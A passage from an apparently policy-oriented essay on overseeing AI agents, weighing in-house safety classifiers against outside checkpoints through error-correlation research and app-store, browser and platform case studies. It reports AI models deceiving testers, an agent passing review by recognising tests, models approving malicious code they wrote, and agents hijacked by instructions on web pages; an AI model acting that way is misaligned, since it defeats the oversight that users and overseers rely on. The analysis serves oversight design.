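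Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on a general test, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a safety test, the correlation was 0.60. Having different owners added almost no independence across a wider group of six frontier models on the general test, where the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's Gemini models with one another.

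The errors of small open-weight models correlated far less with those of the frontier models (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The table below applies the formula to these correlations, using auto mode's 17% as the first miss rate.

| Second check | Its miss rate (assumed) | Correlation with auto mode | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company, similar model | 10% | 0.40 | 6.2% |
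| Different company, similar model | 10% | 0.42 | 6.4% |
| Different company, similar model, less information | 30% | 0.42 | 12.3% |
| Different company, much weaker model | 30% | 0.07 | 6.3% |
| Different company, unrelated misses (assumed) | 30% | 0 | 5.1% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two responses is a different task from blocking an agent's actions. But they suggest that a check run by an outside company with worse information and a similar model could easily do worse than a good in-house check.

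Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that the correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how often a whole panel fails, so the two-check formula can't predict the 51 shared failures.

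Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about it. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, so some cases may be hard for nearly every model but easy for a person. On the same measure of independence, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets. An outside reviewer who employs people could therefore add more than one who relies on another frontier model, though people are far too slow to read every action.

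One problem with panels is that they decide by vote, which can overrule the members who are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Outside checkpoints can each refuse an action alone, so only one party needs to notice a danger to stop it. However, one mistaken party can also block a harmless action.

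### Models that judge their own work

A lab might have a more specific problem if its models judge their own actions leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for risk or correctness. The action appeared either in the model's own earlier turn or in a user's message in a new conversation. The models were often more lenient when the action appeared as their own. In one setting, they were five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction.

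The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation, but fell to between 0.89 and 0.92 when models judged code in the same conversation where they had written it.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. A lab can therefore avoid much of the bias by having a fresh copy of the model check the action, without involving another company. Auto mode's separate classifier already does this in part.

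The evidence on whether models generally prefer their own output is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favored their own answers, 9 marked them down and 3 were close to neutral. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but favored its own work by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models. Grok 4.5 favored its own by only 0.11. A lab should therefore test the particular model it uses as a judge rather than assume that it is biased or unbiased.

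### Who has a reason to refuse?

A lab may also recognize a danger and decide to accept it. Another in-house check, however good, can't prevent this, because the managers who want to ship the product can overrule it. For this problem, having separate owners for the checks matters more than whether their errors are independent.

Legal scholars use the word gatekeeper for a third party that can prevent someone else's misconduct by withholding its cooperation. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such parties liable, as it might an accountant whose client commits fraud. He set out four conditions for this to work:

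1. The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it.
2. The third party doesn't already have enough reason of its own to step in.
3. It can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Integration mainly threatens the third condition. A card network can stop an agent's purchase only if the payment has to go through that network. If a lab also had its own payment system, it could stop using a network that refused too many purchases. The fourth condition is also hard to meet when only the lab can see the whole session.

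A separate party must also be willing to act as a check. Gilson (1990) considered lawyers as gatekeepers against abusive lawsuits and asked both whether lawyers would want the role and whether clients would let them perform it. A small software company that depends on a lab for its customers might not dare to refuse the lab's agent, even if it could. A large platform can refuse more easily, though its power raises other problems. In *The New Gatekeepers*, which examines companies that regulators enlist to police others, Van Loo warns that a poorly designed system creates a large area of unaccountable authority.

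Economists have studied a related problem, in which a company wins over the officials who monitor it. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing tasks and monitoring tools among several self-interested regulators can limit such collusion. Each regulator then has only part of the information, which makes it harder to strike an efficient secret deal with the company.

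*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) applies the idea to accidents. In its model, one monitor can inspect a company before an accident and another can investigate afterward, and both are corruptible. If the same monitor does both jobs, it can spread bribes over the whole relationship, and nobody else will examine what it ignored. If the jobs are separate, the first monitor has to worry that the second will expose both the misconduct and the deal. This makes corruption cheaper to prevent, and both kinds of monitoring happen more often. The paper cites Canada, where the transport department once set aviation safety standards, ran airports and investigated accidents. The government then created an independent body to do the investigations.

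The argument for separating the two jobs seems to apply to an AI lab that approves its own agents and then investigates its own incidents, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, even though a lab is not a public regulator. A lab's employees don't need bribes to go easy on a product that their colleagues want to launch.

Separation also has drawbacks. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that having two regulators instead of one reduced economic efficiency, although it also reduced what the company gained from its private information. Hiriart and colleagues discuss earlier work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe from the same company and the total becomes excessive. Even without corruption, separate checkpoints could create a similar burden if each added its own fee, delay and permission prompt.

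### When a second check weakens the first

The 5.1% in the opening example assumes that auto mode stays as good once the security team starts checking too. But if the security team catches 70% of whatever gets through, then out of every ten extra harmful actions that Anthropic catches, the security team would have stopped seven anyway. Anthropic would have less reason to spend money improving auto mode, and the security team could reason the same way about its own check. If auto mode's miss rate rose from 17% to more than 24%, the pair would do worse than the two in-house checks in the example. If each missed more than 41%, the pair would do worse than auto mode originally did alone.

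According to Knight and Leveson, some advocates of writing several versions of a program openly argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting among the versions would make up for it. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. This would have made each version worse while relying on the assumption that the versions would fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment then contradicted.

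One advantage of single ownership is clear liability, which can reduce the temptation to rely on others. But responsibility can blur inside a large lab, where the harness team may count on the classifier and the classifier team may count on the sandbox.

An outsider with poor information may add little even if it tries hard. A card network that sees only the merchant and the amount might miss 90% of an agent's harmful purchases. If the lab's own check missed 17%, and the two checks' misses were unrelated, 15.3% would still get past both. The network could catch more by declining every unusual payment, but it would also block many purchases that customers wanted.

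The lab could help the outside security team by sharing what it knows, although this might make the team less independent. Suppose the lab's risk scores cut the team's miss rate from 30% to 15%, but the team relies on them so much that *r* rises from 0 to 0.4. The share of harmful actions that both checks miss would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. The lab would do better to share a record of the agent's actions without its own verdict, so that the team could notice what the lab had misjudged.

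## What have app stores, operating systems and browsers stopped in the past?

Apple and Google were vetting other companies' software long before they had to consider AI agents, so their record shows how outside checkpoints work in practice. Apple decides which apps an iPhone will run, and browser makers decide which companies may vouch for a website's identity. Both have used this power against large companies that depended on them, though they were often slow to discover the problems that justified using it.

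### Facebook's research app

Apple normally reviews iPhone apps before the public can download them, but it makes an exception for apps that a company writes for its own staff. Apple gives the company an enterprise certificate, a digital signature that lets those apps run on employees' phones without Apple's approval.

Facebook used its enterprise certificate to distribute an app to the public that Apple hadn't reviewed. From 2016, it paid teenagers and adults $20 a month to install the app, Facebook Research, which collected sensitive data about them, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). Before revoking the certificate, Apple had stopped Facebook from gathering data through Onavo, a VPN app.

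The news site TechCrunch exposed the program in January 2019, and Apple revoked the certificate on January 30. iPhones would then no longer run any app that relied on it, including copies already installed. Facebook's employees lost the apps they used to test unreleased software, arrange transport and order lunch, as TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) describes. Apple restored the certificate within about two days.

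Apple could disable Facebook's research app on every phone at once by revoking the company's certificate, but it did so only after about three years and a news story. By then the revocation was mainly a penalty, since Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019) reports that Facebook shut down the research program after the exposure. It was also crude, because the same certificate covered the lunch menu app. Google admitted breaking the rules of Apple's certificate program too, according to ITPro's *Apple strips Facebook of enterprise certificates after ‘Research’ app furore*. Apple had relied on companies to use their certificates as promised, and at least two of the largest broke that promise.

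### An app that hid from its reviewers

Uber's app went through Apple's review, but Uber misled the reviewers. A 2017 *New York Times* profile of Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, reported that the app had secretly tagged iPhones. Uber could recognize a phone even after its owner had deleted the app and erased the device, which Apple's privacy rules forbade. According to 9to5Mac, which quotes the profile, Kalanick had told his engineers to draw a virtual fence around Apple's headquarters in Cupertino. The app hid the tracking code from anyone inside the fence.

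The deception lasted for months before Apple's engineers noticed it. In 2015, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, summoned Kalanick to a meeting and threatened to remove Uber from the App Store. Kalanick agreed to stop only after that threat, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Uber disputed part of the story, saying it used the technique to prevent fraud, for example by drivers in China who requested rides to earn bonuses (Lui, 2017, *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*).

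Apple didn't have to carry out its threat to remove Uber's app, because Uber couldn't risk losing every customer with an iPhone. Apple's app review was much less effective than the threat, since Uber had passed the review by making its app follow the rules wherever it expected Apple's reviewers to be. AI models can also mislead their testers, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI told it to.

### How browsers dropped Symantec and Entrust

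When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate that ties the web address to the site's encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates after checking that the applicant controls the address. If an authority is careless, a criminal could obtain a certificate for the bank's address and impersonate the bank. Each browser therefore relies on a list of trusted authorities, and it stops accepting an authority's certificates if that authority is removed from the list.

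In early 2017, Google's Chrome team investigated 127 certificates that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued improperly. Symantec's answers to each round of questions revealed further problems, and the number grew to 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google To Distrust Symantec Certificates*. After two months, the team proposed to gradually stop trusting all of Symantec's existing certificates. CircleID (2017) reported that Symantec published a post "strongly objecting" to the proposal.

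At the end of July, Google and the wider community of certificate specialists agreed that independently operated companies would take over the infrastructure for issuing certificates while Symantec rebuilt its own (Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017)). Chrome began by rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, in a version that was reaching users in April 2018 (Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018)), more than a year after the proposal. The delay gave website owners time to replace their certificates but left users relying on certificates that Google no longer considered trustworthy.

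Entrust, another long-established certificate authority, had persistent technical problems from 2020 onward, which led to conflict with Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and other browser makers (Ristić, *Entrust in Trouble*, 2024). On June 27, 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It first set the cutoff for the end of October, then moved it to November 12 to match a major Chrome release (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Unlike Symantec, Entrust didn't fight the decision. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), the company said it was disappointed but understood "what led us here."

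The browser makers had some advantages that an overseer of AI agents would lack. A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so outsiders can inspect the certificate authority's work. The industry had also agreed on written requirements, which made violations easier to prove. In 2015, Symantec told Google that one of its root certificates, which vouch for many others, would no longer follow those requirements, and Google removed it (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*).

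A certificate authority also can't avoid Chrome by relying on other browsers, because few websites would pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if every other browser accepts it. This meets Kraakman's condition that a wrongdoer must not be able to turn to someone else. Website owners can switch to another authority, and Google further limited the disruption from its Entrust decision by applying it only to new certificates. Anthropic's customers had no grace period when they lost Fable in a single evening.

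### Seven minutes per app

Apple rarely has to confront a company as large as Facebook or Uber, and most of its checking is routine. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over the App Store's rules. Evidence from the 2021 trial showed that Apple received about 100,000 submissions a week and had 500 human reviewers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). Apple's software scanned each submission for malware and policy violations before a person reviewed it. If the reviewers spent all of a 40-hour week reviewing, they would have had an average of 12 minutes for each submission.

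Apple rejected 33–35% of submissions between 2017 and 2019, but the judge pointed out that it might have approved or rejected an app for good or bad reasons, so the rate doesn't show whether reviewers stopped the right apps. Apple's former head of app review put the overall error rate at around 15% in 2015, which the judge considered relatively small. The trial didn't establish how many of those errors were harmful apps that got through.

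The judge did find human reviewers useful. The iPhone's operating system scans for malware, checks each developer's signature and confines apps to a sandbox, but a user can still give a dishonest app permission to do harm. A fake dating app, for instance, could ask for someone's photos and then hold them for ransom. A human reviewer can compare an app with its description and question why a tic-tac-toe game requests camera access. The judge also concluded that Apple could review apps without controlling where people download them. A company could therefore screen software without owning the store that distributes it.

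Reviewers have much more trouble with apps that change after approval. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Takeaways From the Trial Court's Decision in Epic v. Apple* (2021) explains that Epic secretly included a new payment option in an August 2020 update to Fortnite. The feature was switched off when Apple's reviewers approved the update. Epic switched it on later that month, letting players pay Epic directly at a lower price and avoid Apple's 30% commission. Apple terminated Epic's developer account on August 28. It could respond quickly because Epic, unlike a fraudster, had publicized what it was doing.

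The table below combines the trial evidence with figures Apple has published since, in Apple (2025), *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) and the *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The weekly numbers for 2024 and 2025 come from *The Mythical App Store Reviewer Month* (Johnson, 2026), an app developer's critique of Apple's review process. The time per submission assumes that Apple still has 500 reviewers, which it has not confirmed for 2025.

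| | 2017–2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions per week | 100,000 | 130,000 | 175,000 |
| Minutes per submission | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Share rejected | 33–35% | | 23% |
| Rejected for hidden features | | 43,000 | 22,000 |
| Removed for changing after approval | | 17,000 | 59,000 |

Apple caught about half as many hidden features before release in 2025 as in the previous year, and removed more than three times as many apps for changing after release. Cheating may have become more common, Apple may have become better at finding it after release, or reviewers may be missing more of it. Apple says new AI tools helped its staff handle a surge of submissions, which it attributes partly to developers' use of AI. Johnson doubts that hiring more reviewers would solve the problem. He considers the number of scams Apple catches inexcusably low, though he bases that judgment partly on what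 he sees in the store.

Safety is also a small part of what the reviewers do. Apple cited its safety guidelines in about 151,000 of its 2.1 million rejections in 2025, or 7%, and its performance rules, which cover problems like crashes and inaccurate descriptions, in about 65%. The 7% understates how much the reviews protect users, because some fraud and privacy cases that users would call unsafe fall under other headings. But a company that takes on this kind of review will spend much of its time on broken apps and spam.

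Developers often correct an app after Apple rejects it, and Apple approved about 387,000 previously rejected submissions in 2025. Developers whose apps are removed from the store rarely get them restored. They appealed 26,305 removals that year, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says it had removed most of the others for fraud or illegality. That may be true, but Apple judges the appeals itself, so the low restoration rate doesn't show that the removals were right.

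### Grok and the app stores

In January 2026, the app stores faced a public scandal. Elon Musk's companies owned both the social network X and Grok, the AI model built into it. X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people and posted the sexualized results, including images of children. A letter to Apple from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cites a *New York Times* report estimating that there were millions of sexualized images within days.

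The case counts against the argument that a single owner oversees AI best. Musk's companies could read the requests, filter the model's output, retrain the model and delete the images from X, all without anyone else's permission. Musk reportedly reacted to the trend with laughing emojis, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. The problem seems to have been a lack of will, which better visibility would not have fixed.

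Wyden and two other Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps immediately and keep them out until Musk dealt with the problem. They argued that the stores' rules already banned such images. They added that doing nothing would undermine the companies' claim that an app store is safer than downloading software directly.

Apple said nothing in public but privately pressured xAI, the company that develops Grok. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content, according to a letter it sent to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April. It rejected xAI's first fix because the "changes didn't go far enough" and warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI made more changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple approved a later version. Google also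 kept Grok in its store, but it is unclear whether Google made similar demands.

The best evidence of Apple's influence on xAI's changes is that Apple rejected xAI's first fix and got a stronger one. Without an outside checkpoint, xAI could have stopped at its first version. MacRumors credits Apple with instigating the changes, but Apple's letter doesn't prove that, because Apple was defending itself to senators who had criticized it, and advocacy groups were publicly pressing both app stores at the same time.

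The stronger version didn't end the problem. NBC found in April that far fewer of these images were appearing on X, but that Grok could still make them if users changed how they asked. X responded that it had extensive safeguards, including continuous monitoring and frequent model updates. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, arguing that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok. No court has tested that claim yet.

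Apple could have gone further and removed X, as it had earlier removed Parler, a much smaller social network, for inadequate content moderation. We can't conclude from two cases that X's size protected it, but removing X would have angered far more of Apple's customers and one of the most powerful people in the world. It would also have left Grok available through a web browser. Removing an app is a much weaker measure when people can also use the service on a website.

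The stores also failed to keep out lesser-known apps that made similar images. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, cites a *Wired* investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Sherman, who campaigns against such apps, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from them. That total appears to include general-purpose apps such as Grok, which people also pay to use for other purposes, so it probably overstates the income from abuse. Even so, a store that takes a share of an app's sales loses money when it removes the app. The same three senators were still questioning the companies about these apps in November (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026).

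### When a government asks for the removal

Governments can use the same checkpoints to remove apps they dislike. Apple says it removed 2,045 apps from its store in at least one country in 2025 because of government demands. Russia accounted for 1,213 of them, Vietnam for 335 and mainland China for 196. Apple removes an app only in the territory of the government that demanded it, so people elsewhere can still download it, but people in that territory cannot.

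These removals made up only about 1% of the nearly 167,000 that Apple reported that year. But the count is a poor measure of their importance, because removing an illegal casino app would count the same as removing the only app that a protest movement uses.

The list includes 39 removals in the United States, all of them apps from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some were among the most popular apps in the country. A law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries barred Apple from distributing them. Apple restored them less than two months later, on February 13, 2025, under an executive order.

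These figures may miss some political pressure. In their January letter about Grok, the senators complained that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps for lawfully reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from leaders of the Department of Homeland Security. None of the 39 American removals in Apple's count was an app of that kind. If an official's request leads Apple to reconsider its own guidelines, Apple can record the removal as an ordinary violation.

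The senators' complaint also shows why one can't judge a checkpoint by how readily it blocks software. Apple and Google removed apps that embarrassed the government faster than they acted against an app that was producing sexual images of children. A company with the power to stop a dangerous agent could use that power just as selectively, depending on who was asking.

### Why review before release works poorly for agents

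A store reviews a particular version of an app. Under the developer agreement at issue in the Epic trial, developers had to resubmit an app when they changed it, and could not download code that altered its main purpose. Epic got around these rules by hiding a feature in the approved version. An AI lab wouldn't need to hide anything, because it could replace the model on its servers, rewrite the model's instructions or connect it to a new service without changing the app on the phone.

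In 2020, Apple rejected iPhone apps from Nvidia, Microsoft and Google that streamed games from their servers. It then changed its rules to allow such services if they submitted every game as a separate app, but none of the three did so. That rule at least made sense for a fixed catalog of games, but an agent has no such catalog because users invent new tasks for it every day.

Even if the model never changed, a reviewer could easily miss a rare failure. If an agent does something harmful on a share *f* of tasks, the chance that a reviewer sees no harm in *n* independent test tasks is:

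P(no harm seen) = (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose the agent causes harm on one task in a thousand. A reviewer who tries 20 tasks has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a million people then give the agent one task each, about 1,000 of them will run into the problem. The reviewer would need to try about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A store could automate those tests, and Apple already uses software to screen submissions. But the calculation holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does for customers. Uber's app behaved differently, and an agent that recognized a test could pass all 3,000 tasks. Even an honest agent might behave well only until it read a malicious instruction on an unfamiliar web page.

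Controls that operate while software is running are more promising. Apple disabled Facebook's research app without having to predict what it would do, and Chrome rejects a certificate it doesn't trust when a user tries to visit the site. An operating system could likewise refuse an agent access to a file or cancel its permissions after a complaint. Someone still has to notice the harm first, as journalists did with Facebook's app.

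Such controls also work only where the agent relies on the outside company's software. If Apple removed ChatGPT from the App Store, a dot already working on OpenAI's cloud computer would keep working, and its owner could still give it instructions from a laptop.

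## What happens when a platform owner polices itself and its rivals?

When an agent no longer depends on software from Apple or any other company, its owner alone must decide when to restrict it. The owner may also decide which rivals' agents can work on its platform. Facebook had similar power over outside apps long before AI agents existed. It controlled which user data those apps could access, and it made money from the activity they helped bring to its platform.

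### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook let outside developers build apps that could collect data about the people who installed them and about those people's friends, many of whom had never heard of the app. In 2014 and 2015, the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica paid an academic researcher to collect such data. According to *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), an announcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, he produced personality scores for about 30 million Americans. He also gave the company names, birthdays, locations and "page likes," in violation of Facebook's policies. Cambridge Analytica used the information in political advertising.

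The SEC (2019) alleges in its court complaint that Facebook knew of the sale by December 2015. For more than two years afterward, Facebook told investors only that someone "may" misuse its users' data. It also told reporters investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook disclosed the incident in March 2018 and later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

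The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a broader case against Facebook, which was already under a 2012 FTC order that prohibited it from misleading users about who received their data. In announcing a new settlement, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook generally gave developers access to vast amounts of data without screening them or their apps, requiring only that they agree to its terms. Facebook said it would punish violations that came to its attention, but the FTC alleged that it did so inconsistently, often depending on whether it benefited financially from the developer.

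Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order. It created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and took away Mark Zuckerberg's power to dismiss the company's privacy compliance officers. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the privacy program complied, with civil and criminal penalties for a false statement. An outside assessor had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said. Facebook also had to cut off developers who could not justify their need for particular data.

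### Did Facebook lack control or motive?

Facebook lost control of the data the researcher had copied. It could close his app but couldn't delete the files on Cambridge Analytica's computers. An AI lab has the same problem when its agent emails a customer list to a stranger.

But Facebook had full control before the data left its platform. It had designed the feature that gave apps data about users' friends, and it decided which apps could use it. In April 2014 it announced that it would end the practice, but it separately told developers with existing apps that they had another year. According to the FTC, some developers kept their access until at least June 2018. Facebook could have cut off that access and had publicly promised to do so, so a lack of technical control is a poor explanation for the four-year delay.

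Screening is harder to judge, because checking every developer in advance would have been expensive and a company could honestly underestimate the danger. Having too few staff can also make enforcement inconsistent. The claim about financial benefit is the strongest evidence that motive was the problem, but it is an allegation from a case that settled before trial. Technical limits played no part in Facebook's two years of silence. On balance, the record suggests that Facebook could have prevented much of the harm but had too little reason to.

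The earlier order is also a warning about outside oversight. The FTC alleges that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page that told users their friends' apps could receive their information. The FTC did not bring a case until 2019. Facebook already had the power to restrict its developers, so the new order's personal certifications and independent assessor were meant to change what its managers wanted and what outsiders could find out.

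### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Platform owners may act much more quickly when the software they are restricting belongs to a competitor. The restriction can still be justified, because a rule can protect users and harm a rival at the same time. Judging it requires looking separately at the owner's stated reason, the evidence for that reason and what the owner stands to gain.

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the public dispute to November 2025. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, but neither kept Comet out, so Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily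 barred the Assistant from Amazon accounts, though she considered the question close.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. Its decision depended on how Comet works, as described in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant as a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either hacking law. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying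 lawsuit went back to the district court.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing. The security concern is reasonable, because the Assistant sends pictures of a logged-in shopping account to another company and a malicious page could try to hijack the Assistant. Google built many restrictions into Chrome's agent for that reason. But the appeals court decided only who was using Amazon's computers, not whether Comet was safe.

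Amazon's commercial interest is easier to see. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity had its own stake in the dispute, but a shopper who sends an agent to buy batteries will probably look at fewer ads. Amazon could want the ban for both safety and commercial reasons, and a court order against a dangerous agent would also have kept out a safe competitor.

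The ruling weakens websites' control over the agents that visit them, and websites are one of the few outside checks that a lab can't buy or build. Amazon may still set terms of service and try to block agents technically. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that contract and tort claims remain possible. But Amazon turned to hacking law because its technical blocks had failed.

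The ruling may also protect some agents better than others. WSGR Data Advisor's lawyers recommend that agent makers avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools use. OpenAI's dots normally work from OpenAI's cloud computers, which contact websites directly. An integrated lab could therefore have a weaker defense than Perplexity did. But the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the Assistant's use of Amazon, and nobody knows how it would treat a dot.

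### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

Companies use WhatsApp's business interface to exchange messages with customers, and until January 2026 people could also use it to talk to ChatGPT and other AI assistants. On October 15, 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, introduced terms banning providers of general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban took effect on January 15 and left Meta's own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp.

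A Meta spokesperson said the spread of chatbots had overloaded systthat Meta hadn't built for them, according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). This might be partly true, since people can send a chatbot far more messages than they send an airline. But WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots depended on what a company sold, not how much traffic it generated. A travel company's booking bot faced no restriction, as PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* explains, while a small AI developer with a few hundred users had to leave. A cap on messages would have addressed the strain more directly.

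Regulators were unconvinced. Italy's authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and displaying it more prominently than competing services. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, which it said could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025)). The European Commission opened its own case that month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rivals for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026)). The order was to last until the investigation ended, or June 2029 at the latest (Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026)).

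Meta said it would appeal, calling the order regulatory overreach that let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That is a fair complaint about price, but it doesn't justify a total ban. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected the claim that technical pressures justified excluding rivals (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The decision is provisional, because the Commission has found only an apparent violation and is still investigating.

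The gap between the stated reason and the rule is clearer here than in the other access disputes. Meta had a dominant messaging service and its own assistant to promote, and its restriction removed every competing assistant regardless of the load it caused. The Commission has also acted against the owner of an operating system, giving Google binding instructions in July 2026 to put rival AI assistants on an equal footing on Android, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*.

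### ByteDance's phone and Anthropic's subscriptions

App makers can also resist an agent that has the phone's own permissions. In December 2025, ByteDance and the Chinese phone maker ZTE released an experimental phone on which ByteDance's Doubao assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Within days, users who let it operate WeChat had trouble staying logged in, and Alibaba's shopping and payment apps resisted it too. Tencent, which owns WeChat, suggested that its existing security controls might have been responsible. ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and then restricted its use in banking and payment apps.

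Tencent's explanation is believable, because software that controls a phone on its owner's behalf looks much like malware that has taken the phone over. ByteDance's retreat from payment apps suggests it accepted at least part of the security argument. But Tencent and Alibaba compete with ByteDance in AI and earn money when people open their apps, and outsiders can't tell from a failed login whether security or business interests mattered more. OpenAI would meet the same resistance if it sold a phone built around agents. Owning the operating system would let it give its agent permission to tap any button, but the company behind an app could still refuse the agent's requests.

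Anthropic's dispute concerned the harness. Some customers were using flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which started at $20 a month, to run outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, often around the clock. Anthropic stopped allowing this in April 2026. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that customers could still use Claude in those programs if they paid by usage. Anthropic's Boris Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API.

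Anthropic gave capacity as its reason and did not present the change as a safety measure. That reason is better supported than Meta's. An agent that runs all day costs far more to serve than a person who chats for an hour, and Anthropic had already limited its own subscribers' use at busy times. It also left outside harnesses a way to keep operating. But the change gave Anthropic more control over prices and made its own Claude Code cheaper by comparison, and it came after OpenClaw's creator had gone to work for OpenAI.

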